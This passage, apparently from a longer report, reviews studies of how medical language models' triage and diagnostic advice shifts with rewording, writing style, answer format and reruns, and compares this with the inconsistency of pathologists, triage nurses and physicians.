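The choice of measure matters less for ranking models within one study. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked this on 500 of their reworded X-ray questions. They compared the share of questions on which at least one rewording changed the original answer with the share of all pairs of rewordings that produced different answers. The two measures correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order. The researchers excluded 3% to 9% of responses, mostly for lacking a clear yes or no. A change from "yes" to "possibly" would therefore not have counted, although a radiologist might well care about it.

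### Rewording the question

The most careful measurements of how rewording changes answers come from small models. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA and DiagnosisQA. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in ten ways and kept the 1,761 rewordings that passed automated checks and a clinician's review. Their method involves no random draw, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

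For each question, they calculated two measures. The first is sensitivity:

sensitivity = rewordings with a different answer from the original / all rewordings

For the second, worst-case instability, each version of the question, including the original, scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't:

worst-case instability = highest score − lowest score

Averaged over all questions, this gives the share on which the wording decided whether the model was right.

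Across the 16 models, average sensitivity ranged from 7% to 16% on DiagnosisQA and from 7% to 17% on MedQA. Worst-case instability was much higher, ranging from 18% to 34% on DiagnosisQA and from 15% to 37% on MedQA. For example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on only 7% of DiagnosisQA rewordings, but for 20% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether its answer was correct.

A low worst-case figure can be misleading. The lowest on MedQA, 15%, came from the smallest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, when guessing among the five options would get 20%. A model this weak can switch from one wrong option to another without affecting this figure, and its sensitivity was an unremarkable 11%.

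Models changed their answers most when the researchers reframed the question or replaced clinical terms with everyday language, and least when they expanded abbreviations or switched between active and passive voice. The sensitivity to everyday language is a problem for patients, who mostly describe their symptoms that way.

Extra medical training didn't reliably make the models more stable. The researchers compared seven general models with medical versions of the same size and family on both collections. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. The medical version was less stable in that comparison, but one such result in 14 could easily be chance.

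Compression made more of a difference. The main results come from models compressed to four bits, but the researchers also ran eight of the larger models at full precision. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the compressed model had higher worst-case instability, by up to 8 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B on DiagnosisQA, worst-case instability rose from 12% at full precision to 20% after compression.

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, found that the most consistent model can be one of the least accurate. She put 600 questions to five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters at temperature 0, wording each question in five prompt styles. Her consistency score is the share of the five styles that produce the most common answer, so answers of A, B, B, B and A score 0.6. On MedQA, Gemma 2 had the highest average score, 0.89, and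 gave the same answer in all five styles on 63.5% of questions, but its most common answer was right 40% of the time. Llama 3.2 was fully consistent on 35% of questions and right on 49%.

These two studies show how hard it is to compare flip rates, even for the same model. Both tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on questions from MedQA. In Hariprasad's test, the model's answer changed at least once on 65% of questions, while Alkaeed's team measured a worst-case instability of 33%. Hariprasad counted every change of answer, including changes from one wrong option to another and replies that contained no valid option. One of her five prompt styles also told the model to answer as a practising physician, which adds an instruction rather than just rewording the prompt. With that style, another model, Phi-3 Mini, got 26.5% of MedQA questions right, compared with 42.5% to 48% with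 the other four.

### Are frontier models steadier?

The most direct comparison between frontier models and weaker ones comes from a study of chest X-rays, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026). Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues asked models that read both images and text whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, using 1,000 cases and four equivalent prompts, again without random draws. They treated each prompt as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

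They ran two experiments. In one, they removed the X-ray or the accompanying text, or replaced one of them with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In the other, they added up to five old reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray. The prompts differed somewhat between the experiments, so only figures in the same column of the table can be compared directly.

| Model | Kappa, with missing or swapped inputs | Kappa, with unrelated reports |
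|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (frontier) | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 (frontier) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MedGemma | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.05 | 0.24 |

With only two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 50%, so we can calculate a maximum rate of disagreement from kappa. For GPT-5, two prompts would disagree on at most 12% of cases in the first experiment and at most 3% in the second. The two frontier models were steadier than most of the open ones, but Qwen-2 VL, an open model, was steadier than both in the first experiment.

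The unrelated reports themselves also turned 1% to 3% of GPT-5's correct answers and about 1% of Gemini 3 Pro's into wrong ones, compared with 9% to 18% of LLaVA 1.5's and 13% to 21% of Janus-Pro's.

Like MedGemma-27B, the frontier models may be consistent partly because they make little use of the image. GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases, whether it had both the X-ray and the text or only the text. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%.

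There is some evidence that frontier models are less sensitive to wording, at least on a yes-or-no question about an X-ray. We know less about longer answers to patients' own messages, and newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The rates from Alkaeed and Hariprasad, and the rates for agents' orders, apply only to small models. But stronger models still give varying answers when the same prompt is rerun, as the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol show.

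Reasoning before answering may make a model less consistent. Alkaeed's team didn't test this, but Young and Matthews asked five models to work through each triage case step by step. For four of the five, changing the patient's name and gender then altered the urgency level much more often. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate rose from 12% to 57.5%. These were ordinary models following an instruction to reason, so models trained to reason may behave differently.

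Testing how rewording changes commercial models' answers is also harder when researchers can't turn off random sampling. They need to run each version of a question several times and check whether answers to different versions differ more than repeated answers to the same one. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) uses this design to compare methods of accessing GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, running every health question three times with each method.

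Small models still matter to patients, because a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company may have to run one on its own machines. That hospital would have reason to test the exact compressed version it plans to install, with its staff's wording and at the temperature it will use.

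## When do two differently worded queries describe the same case?

The charge of arbitrariness holds only if the two queries describe the same case. If a rewording drops the word "sudden" from a description of a headache and the model's advice changes, the missing fact may be the reason.

Researchers change queries in several ways, and a good clinician wouldn't treat all of them alike.

| Kind of change | Example | Should a good clinician's advice change? |
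|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction" | No |
| Style that may hint at who is writing | typos, capitals, "Oh god", "I'm not sure" | Rarely, though hedging may call for a question |
| Remark that carries weak evidence | "My friend said it's nothing serious" | Perhaps, if the case is borderline |
| Answer format | one letter instead of a paragraph | The form has to change, but the judgement of urgency shouldn't |

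### Checking a paraphrase

A quick way to check a paraphrase is to have a program turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that this can fail badly in medicine. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar because they share a subject and most of their words, even though they mean opposite things. The method can also miss differences in timing and severity.

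Alkaeed's team instead used entailment models, which estimate the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The check has to run in both directions because a rewording that loses a fact passes in only one. For example, "I have a sudden headache" implies "I have a headache", but the reverse doesn't hold. The researchers kept a rewording only if at least two of three models gave an entailment probability of 0.85 or more in both directions and a low probability of contradiction.

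Of the 2,000 rewordings that GPT-4o-mini wrote, 1,776 passed. Two language models then judged whether each one kept its clinical meaning, and a clinician who couldn't see their verdicts reviewed the same rewordings over three weeks. The clinician rejected 15 and kept 8 that the language models had marked for removal, which left 1,761.

The clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the rewordings that had passed the entailment check, so the check seems to let few bad ones through. But this was one person's judgement, and the clinician didn't review the 224 rewordings that had failed. Some of those may have been valid, and if they were also the ones that changed the wording most, the flip rates from this study may be too low.

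These were exam questions, which state the facts in full. Patients' own messages are harder to imitate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 triage vignettes in a patient's voice, with instructions to add and remove nothing. A physician found that 8 of the 60 rewrites changed the content or the urgency. Four softened the cues to urgency, two weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results, one had a relative tell the story, and one added "I don't have labs". An entailment check might miss a softened cue, because a message can sound less alarming and still state every fact.

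### Typos, capitals and tone

A clinician shouldn't send people home because they type in capitals, but style is occasionally informative. Someone who suddenly can't type properly may be having a stroke, and "I think I've developed a rash" is a less certain report than "I've developed a rash". When a patient hedges like this, it makes sense to ask about it.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues measured how much style affects language models' advice. They used 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, excluding conditions tied to one sex. They made nine altered versions of each question. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, two added hedging or colourful language, and the other five used exclamation marks, typos, extra spaces, all capitals or all lower case.

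GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times at temperature 0.7. The smaller Llama then labelled the replies by whether they recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or using a clinical resource such as a test. The researchers compared each change with the variation between repeated answers to the original message.

All nine changes altered the advice about managing at home more often than a rerun did. The difference ranged from 5.4 percentage points for capitals to 12.9 for colourful language, with typos at 7.0 and hedging at 9.8. The effects on the other two kinds of advice were smaller, and no change except colourful language added much more than 3 points.

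Overall accuracy didn't change, but the changes made the models wrongly tell patients to manage at home more often, by about 4 percentage points on average. The researchers judged the models' answers against clinicians' answers, which they had for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones.

Women fared worse under most of the changes. Advice about seeing a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often failed to tell women to see one when they needed to. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men under several of the changes, but the models were more likely to tell a woman to manage at home when she needed care. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. If some groups tend to write in styles that make the models less likely to recommend needed care, patients don't all have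 the same odds of being told to get it.

Some of the altered messages may not have meant the same thing as the originals. The instructions for colourful language asked for words such as "really" and "very", and "very tired" describes a worse symptom than "tired". But worse symptoms should lead to more care, and the models more often shifted their advice for these patients towards managing at home, so this flaw doesn't explain the result.

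The result for extra spaces is less certain. In the paper's printed example, the altered message from a 51-year-old woman contains the stray word "male" twice, and the version meant to omit her gender still lists it as male. These may be printing errors. If they were also in the test data, women's messages misstated their sex and men's didn't, which could account for some of the gap.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on more than 1,300 cases, using seven of the changes. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points on average, both on written cases and in multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient. Every change lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points, which suggests that the models are sensitive to changes in general more than to any one style. All four models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

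### What a friend thinks

A friend's opinion isn't just a matter of style, because it may be weak evidence. Suppose that friends say "it's nothing serious" to 60% of the people who can safely wait and 40% of those who need the emergency department. Then the remark should lower the odds of an emergency by a third:

odds after the remark = odds before × (0.40 / 0.60)

Taking the remark into account lowers a 50% chance of needing emergency care to 40%, but lowers a 95% chance only to about 93%. A careful clinician might therefore change a borderline decision because of the remark, but not a clear one.

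Ramaswamy and colleagues tested such remarks in their study of ChatGPT Health, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added test results or examination findings. They ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as lack of insurance, and remarks about how serious the problem was, producing 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct urgency, choosing a single level for half of the vignettes and accepting either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

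In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the advice shifted from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw counts give about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. In the vignettes with only one correct level, remarks had no significant effect on under-triage, which occurred in 13.4% of responses with a remark and 17.9% without one.

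This is roughly what we would expect from a careful clinician, and 30 of the 32 shifts with a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The study's abstract attributes the shifts to family or friends minimising the symptoms, but some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. The published totals combine the two kinds of remark, so they don't show whether the advice moved in the direction the remark suggested. If reassurance often made the advice more urgent, there would be a much stronger case for calling the advice arbitrary.

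The same study contains a better example of an irrelevant detail changing the output. ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a banner that links to a US crisis line. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests don't show that a suicidal person is safe. The effect was reversed in another scenario, where the banner appeared in all 16 responses with test results and in 7 without them.

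### One letter or a paragraph

The study became known for a different finding, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The 64 responses behind that figure came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them, 28 of which were for asthma. When the researchers later tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%, but that figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

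In every query, Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. A peer reviewer objected that real patients don't write like this and suggested allowing open-ended answers. The researchers kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible. They tried no other wordings of the prompt, and they listed the forced choice as a limitation. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

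In a reply published in March 2026, Fraile Navarro's team tested five models on an asthma scenario of their own. Each model had to answer with a letter in 25 trials and could answer in free text in another 25. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of the letter trials and all 25 free-text trials. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in every trial. In the reply's title, the team blamed the evaluation format, "not model capability".

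A later version of the paper, whose new title includes the phrase "not only model capability", weakens that claim. In a second experiment, the team ran Ramaswamy's 60 original vignettes through six models, without the added remarks and barriers. This time free text did slightly worse. The models' advice was acceptable in 81.8% of answers to the original prompt, 78.7% of free-text answers to the patient-style rewrites, and 84.4% of single-letter answers to those same rewrites.

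The table shows how often the patient was sent to the emergency department in the four vignettes the 52% figure is based on. Where two numbers appear, the two automated judges classified the free-text answers differently.

| Vignette | Six models, original prompt, letter | Six models, patient's wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, free text | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
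| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 16 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 3 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 16 |

For the six models, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 21% with the patient's wording and a letter, and 50% with the patient's wording and free text. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", although the advice was typically to be seen the same day. Many also included advice on when to go straight to the emergency department, as the ketoacidosis replies did.

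A good clinician's answer would also depend on the format. If she had to pick one lettered option for a patient with possible ketoacidosis, she might well choose the emergency department, because she couldn't add "unless your ketones are normal". In conversation, she could tell the patient to check their ketones first. The two answers differ, but they can express the same judgement. The format would matter more if software passed on only the letter, because the patient would then never see the conditions attached to it.

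The critique doesn't account for all of ChatGPT Health's errors. In the asthma case with test results, the six other models chose the emergency department every time with the same forced-letter prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 responses. Those 16 included responses to versions with added remarks and barriers, but ChatGPT Health also gave the less urgent answer in the version without them. The forced letter alone therefore can't explain these errors. ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5-mini, which may be part of the reason.

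The two teams also disagree about the right answer for asthma. The patient in the vignette has wheezed for 12 hours and used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, but can still speak in full sentences. In the version with test results, his carbon dioxide level is also slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat those results as a sign of impending respiratory failure and cite asthma guidelines in support. The physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro's team didn't think the patient had to go to the emergency department in either version. Ramaswamy's argument seems stronger for the version with test results, since rising carbon dioxide in an asthma attack can mean the patient is tiring. With symptoms alone, the dispute is harder to settle, and a model that sends this patient to a doctor the same day may not be wrong.

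Neither study shows how ChatGPT Health would have responded in free text. The product wasn't available where Fraile Navarro's team works, so they tested other models. Only one physician checked their rewrites, and they ran each model only twice per vignette in most formats. Ramaswamy's team ran each condition only once, so when ChatGPT Health under-triaged the ketoacidosis case with test results in 5 of 16 responses, we can't tell how much of the variation came from the conditions and how much from chance.

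Later tests of other chatbots have found much lower rates of under-triage, though on different cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). On the trials that clinicians agreed were clear emergencies, the rate was 8.1%. In the respiratory comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Ramaswamy's team had cautioned that their results came from a single point in time. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they advise people with worsening or worrying symptoms to seek medical care directly rather than rely on a chatbot alone.

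### Letting the model ask

Tests that allow only one message omit much of triage. Fraile Navarro's team collected 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages. Of these, 60% made emergency care conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. When a model can ask follow-up questions, two patients who at first leave out different details may end up giving the same information, so tests should compare the final advice each patient receives.

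On this view, equivalence depends on what patients could report if asked, as well as what they happen to type first. In the Oxford headache example, the cases were equivalent even though the messages weren't, so the person whom GPT-4o told to rest could fairly complain that it never asked about the onset.

Conversation makes testing harder because a model may ask different questions in different runs. *ELICITED* (2026) tests interactive triage on cases from health records. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made a severe error, defined as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. In Ramaswamy's study, however, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't predict which answers to the same vignette were right.

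Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions without a second model inventing the replies. Researchers could then change only the wording of the first message and see whether the model still gathers the same facts and gives the same advice.

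## Are clinicians more consistent than the models?

Clinicians who see the same case twice change their answers more often than some models do when rerun. This comparison is rough because most studies tested clinicians and models on different cases.

When the US physician Joann Elmore had a skin biopsy, three independent readings ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe two lotteries that can produce such a spread, one over which professional decides and one over the occasion. The occasion matters because the same professional may judge the same case differently when tired, in another mood, or after a different run of cases. Three readings can't show how much each lottery contributed, since each reader might have given a different answer on another day.

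### Reading the same slide twice

Elmore's experience led to the Melanoma Pathology Study, or M-Path, which measured both lotteries. *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) reports its main results. The study recruited 187 pathologists in ten US states, and each read 48 slides from a collection of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again in a new order, without being told that they had seen them before.

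The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, each with a suggested treatment. The margin is the width of surrounding skin that the surgeon removes.

| First diagnosis | Suggested treatment | Same pathologist agrees later | Another pathologist agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless or mildly abnormal mole | None | 77% | 71% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | Margin under 5 mm | 35% | 25% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | Margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 60% | 45% |
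| Early invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm | 63% | 46% |
| More advanced invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm, perhaps lymph node biopsy and drugs | 83% | 77% |
| All slides | | 67% (kappa 0.57) | 55% (kappa 0.42) |

A third of the diagnoses changed when the same pathologist read the same slide again. Two different pathologists disagreed about 45% of the time, only 12 points more, so much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists comes from each one's own inconsistency.

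Most changes were to a neighbouring class, but some were drastic. Of 1,506 initial diagnoses of a harmless or mildly abnormal lesion, 44 (3%) changed to invasive melanoma on the second reading. Of 1,031 initial diagnoses of the more advanced melanoma, 30 changed to a harmless, mildly abnormal or moderately abnormal mole.

The test was harder than ordinary practice. Only 10% of the slides belonged to the mildest class, compared with 83% of routine biopsies of this kind, and the pathologists couldn't order further tests or ask a colleague. Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses in practice.

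Experts also disagree with one another. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight specialists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel finally labelled non-invasive melanoma.

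The published vote counts imply that two of these specialists would agree about 80% of the time. In the study by Lockfisch's team, two copies of the least stable image classifier agreed on 89.4% of breast ultrasound images. The specialists chose among four categories and the classifier among fewer, so this doesn't prove that the copies were more consistent. It suggests, though, that their disagreement wasn't unusual by human standards.

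Some of the disagreement comes from the rules pathologists have to apply. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018) reclassified M-Path's existing readings of invasive melanomas under newer staging rules. These rules lowered a thickness cut-off from 1.0 to 0.8 mm and dropped the count of dividing cells, which are hard to identify reliably. For the earliest stage, agreement between pathologists rose from 41% to 51%, and pathologists' agreement with their own earlier readings rose from 59% to 64%. The new rules also changed which slides belonged to that stage, which may account for part of the gain.

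Pathologists' diagnoses can also shift together over time, which a study of their agreement won't detect. In *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* (2024), Elder describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined lesions 20 years later without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions first called abnormal moles. Elder argues that many early melanomas would never have harmed the patient, so the newer, more alarming diagnosis may often be the worse one.

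### Triage nurses

Triage nurses work from written rules, which should make them more consistent. In the Manchester Triage System, a nurse picks a flowchart for the patient's complaint, then a feature on that flowchart, called a discriminator, which determines one of five levels of urgency. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* (2018), De Souza, Chianca and colleagues sent 28 written cases to Brazilian nurses trained in the system. They compared 361 nurses' answers with an answer key, and 153 of those nurses' answers with their own earlier ones, but did not compare nurses with one another.

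| What the nurse chose | Kappa with the answer key | Kappa with the nurse's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Discriminator | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Level of urgency | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The nurses chose the correct level for an average of 21.7 of the 28 cases (78%), which gave the kappa of 0.69. A kappa of 0.70 between a nurse's two attempts therefore implies that the nurse changed roughly one level in five. Two runs of the GPT-5.2 tool that Heerschap's team tested differed about as often (16% to 27%), while two runs of Gemini-3-Flash differed far less often (0.4%).

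The cases differed, and the nurses' rate could be too high or too low. The researchers kept only cases whose descriptions three specialists had judged clear, and some nurses may have remembered their first answers. Both would make the nurses look more consistent than they are with real patients. But many of the nurses were new to triage, which may have lowered the rate. The kappa between nurses' first and second answers was 0.74 for those with one to five years of triage experience and 0.62 for those with less than a year.

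*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015) measured agreement among 69 nurses from four Swiss hospitals who rated 30 written cases. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that here gave partial credit for near misses.

Yet the nurses chose the official level in only 59.6% of their answers and under-triaged in 26.8%. Their agreement was higher than their accuracy partly because two nurses who picked neighbouring levels were counted as largely agreeing. But they also made the same mistakes. Only one of the 69 nurses chose the official level for a patient with chronic lung disease, breathlessness and fever. Jordi and colleagues doubt that written cases are the best way to judge a nurse's skill, so the true error rate may be lower. Even so, high agreement among clinicians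 is no better proof of accuracy than high agreement among models.

### When the doctor on duty changes the treatment

To test whether the choice of clinician matters in real care, and not only in written cases or old slides, researchers can use emergency departments, where patients usually see whichever doctor is free. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared frequent and infrequent opioid prescribers among emergency doctors in the same hospitals. The frequent prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of their patients, and the infrequent prescribers to 7.3%.

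The two groups, about 378,000 patients in all, had similar diagnoses and other characteristics. Patients who had seen a frequent prescriber had 30% higher odds of long-term opioid use afterwards. If 1% of the other group became long-term users, about 1.3% of the frequent prescribers' patients would.

The study didn't randomise patients, so unrecorded differences may explain part of the result. It also doesn't show which prescribing rate was right, since doctors who seldom prescribe may leave some people in pain. But a threefold difference between colleagues with similar patients is hard to explain by the patients' needs.

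### The two lotteries in a model

The lottery over who decides resembles predictive multiplicity, and the lottery over the occasion resembles rerun variation, but neither match is exact.

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among equally accurate models, whereas clinicians disagree partly because some are more skilled than others. Patients also see different clinicians depending on the staff roster, but a hospital usually picks one model and uses it for everyone.

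A tired doctor may do worse with every patient that evening, and rest would help, whereas a language model's answers vary because of random sampling, which a patient at home can repeat in seconds. A pathologist's second reading after eight months also differs from rerunning a model, because the pathologist may have learned something or adopted stricter criteria in the meantime. Such a change is more like a company replacing its model with a new version.

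Rewording variation doesn't fit either lottery. The human equivalent would be a doctor whose advice changed because the patient described the same facts differently. M-Path couldn't measure this because a slide has no wording, and the study of Brazilian nurses couldn't because they read the same text both times. In one of the few direct comparisons, by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, a change of tone shifted physicians' advice less than the models'.

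### Fifty dilemmas

Most of the cases so far have had an answer that experts would call right. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) instead studied decisions that depend on values. Their test, VALUEPRISM, contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. A language model drafted the cases, then physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60, and edited almost half of the rest.

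In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in both sides of her brain. She could survive, perhaps with serious lifelong disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The doctor must either insert a new line and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. The law and the hospital's policy allow both.

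The researchers put each dilemma to 12 models ten times at temperature 1 and let them answer in prose. A panel of 25 US physicians, mostly from academic hospitals, answered each dilemma once.

The physicians often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.24, which with two options means that a typical pair agreed on only about 62% of the dilemmas. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

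To measure how evenly the answers to one dilemma were split, Chandak and colleagues used entropy. If a share p of the answers favours one option,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Ten identical answers score 0, nine against one scores 0.47, and an even split scores 1. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so each of them gave the same recommendation all ten times on more than half of the dilemmas. When the researchers retested ten of the models without instructing them to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one option and the models were almost as consistent, so the instruction does not by itself explain their consistency.

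The models' figure comes from asking one model ten times and the physicians' from asking 25 people once each, so the two figures don't show that the models were more consistent. A physician who faced the same dilemma ten times might also choose the same option every time. The gap narrows when agreement between different models is compared with agreement between different physicians, which is fairer. Pairs of models had the same most common answer on 60% to 92% of the dilemmas, and pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82%.

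The models' answers also did not vary more on dilemmas where the physicians disagreed more. The researchers correlated each model's entropy with the physicians' entropy across the dilemmas. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 and averaged almost exactly zero. A family who asked one of these models the same question repeatedly could not tell from the consistency of its answers whether doctors were divided about their case.

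One standard the researchers apply is that a model should reproduce the doctors' split, so that if 55% of physicians favour an option, 55% of its replies should too. The models clearly fail this standard, but a model that met it would give families in identical situations different advice at random. A model could convey the disagreement better by telling each family that doctors differ and why. The models already did some of this, since their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option.

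Wording seemed to have little effect on the models' answers. The researchers tested three models after rewording the phrases that carried each case's values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words in those phrases. On average, fewer than 9% of answers then departed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58), though the rate rose very slightly as more words changed. This doesn't prove that rewording has no effect, because when most cases don't change at all, such a test can miss a few that change a lot.

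The models did respond when the meaning changed. After the researchers reversed one of the values, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, 23% of answers differed from the usual choice. Keeping the same recommendation in the other 77% may be reasonable when the other considerations point the same way, but some of the consistency could also come from giving the patient's wishes little weight.

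To estimate those weights, the researchers tagged each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) four values: respect for the patient's choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then looked for the weights that best predicted each decision-maker's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of weight × (option 1's tag − option 2's tag)

As a group, the physicians gave respect for the patient's choices 44% of the total weight, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6%. GPT-5.2 gave 68% to doing good, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 53% to avoiding harm. Eight of the 12 models were closer to the physicians' combined profile than the most distant 5% of physicians, but only two were closer than the typical physician.

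These profiles are less certain than the choices themselves, because the top value changed for half of the models when physicians tagged the options again. But the models differ enough that a hospital's choice of product could decide the advice for all of its patients in some dilemmas. An update can also change the advice. GPT-5.6 Sol's most common answer differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50 dilemmas.

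### "Doctors vary too"

Defenders of clinical AI can cite these studies to show that doctors vary too. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect consistency, because the patient's alternative is usually an inconsistent clinician or no help at all. If a hospital relies on pathologists who reverse themselves on a third of difficult slides, it would need a better reason to reject an image reader than the fact that 10% of its readings would change with another copy of the model.

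But the reply doesn't show that either kind of variation is acceptable. M-Path's researchers responded to their findings by calling for a simpler classification, better laboratory tests, and reports that state uncertainty. If a second reading would have meant a smaller operation, the patient has the same grievance whether a person or a program did the reading, even though the other is also unreliable.

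The reply can also mislead by comparing different kinds of variation. VALUEPRISM makes models look steady if we compare their reruns with disagreement between doctors. But models can look erratic if we compare small models' results on reworded text with a nurse's answers to an unchanged text. A fair test would give clinicians and models the same cases twice, once unchanged and once reworded, and would separately compare disagreement among clinicians with disagreement among models.

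Some disagreement between doctors isn't a fault. Two doctors can weigh a newborn's suffering against her parents' wishes differently, and both can be reasonable. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability, and a profession may well want some variety of this kind. Negligence law also accepts a range of practice. Each doctor can also defend the choice and reconsider it after talking to the parents. If a model recommends intensive care in one run and comfort care in the next, the change doesn't reflect a difference in values, because the same model with the same priorities produced both answers.

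Pathologists' values can affect their diagnoses. A pathologist who most fears missing a cancer will call more borderline lesions melanoma than a colleague who worries about needless surgery. This might explain some of the disagreement between the two, but it is a poor explanation for why a pathologist would reverse their own diagnosis eight months later.

Even when both doctors are reasonable, the parents didn't choose which one would be on duty. The doctors' disagreement is a good reason to tell the parents that opinions differ and ask what matters most to them, but a much weaker reason to let the decision depend on who is on duty.

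## Does human judgement filter out the model's variation?

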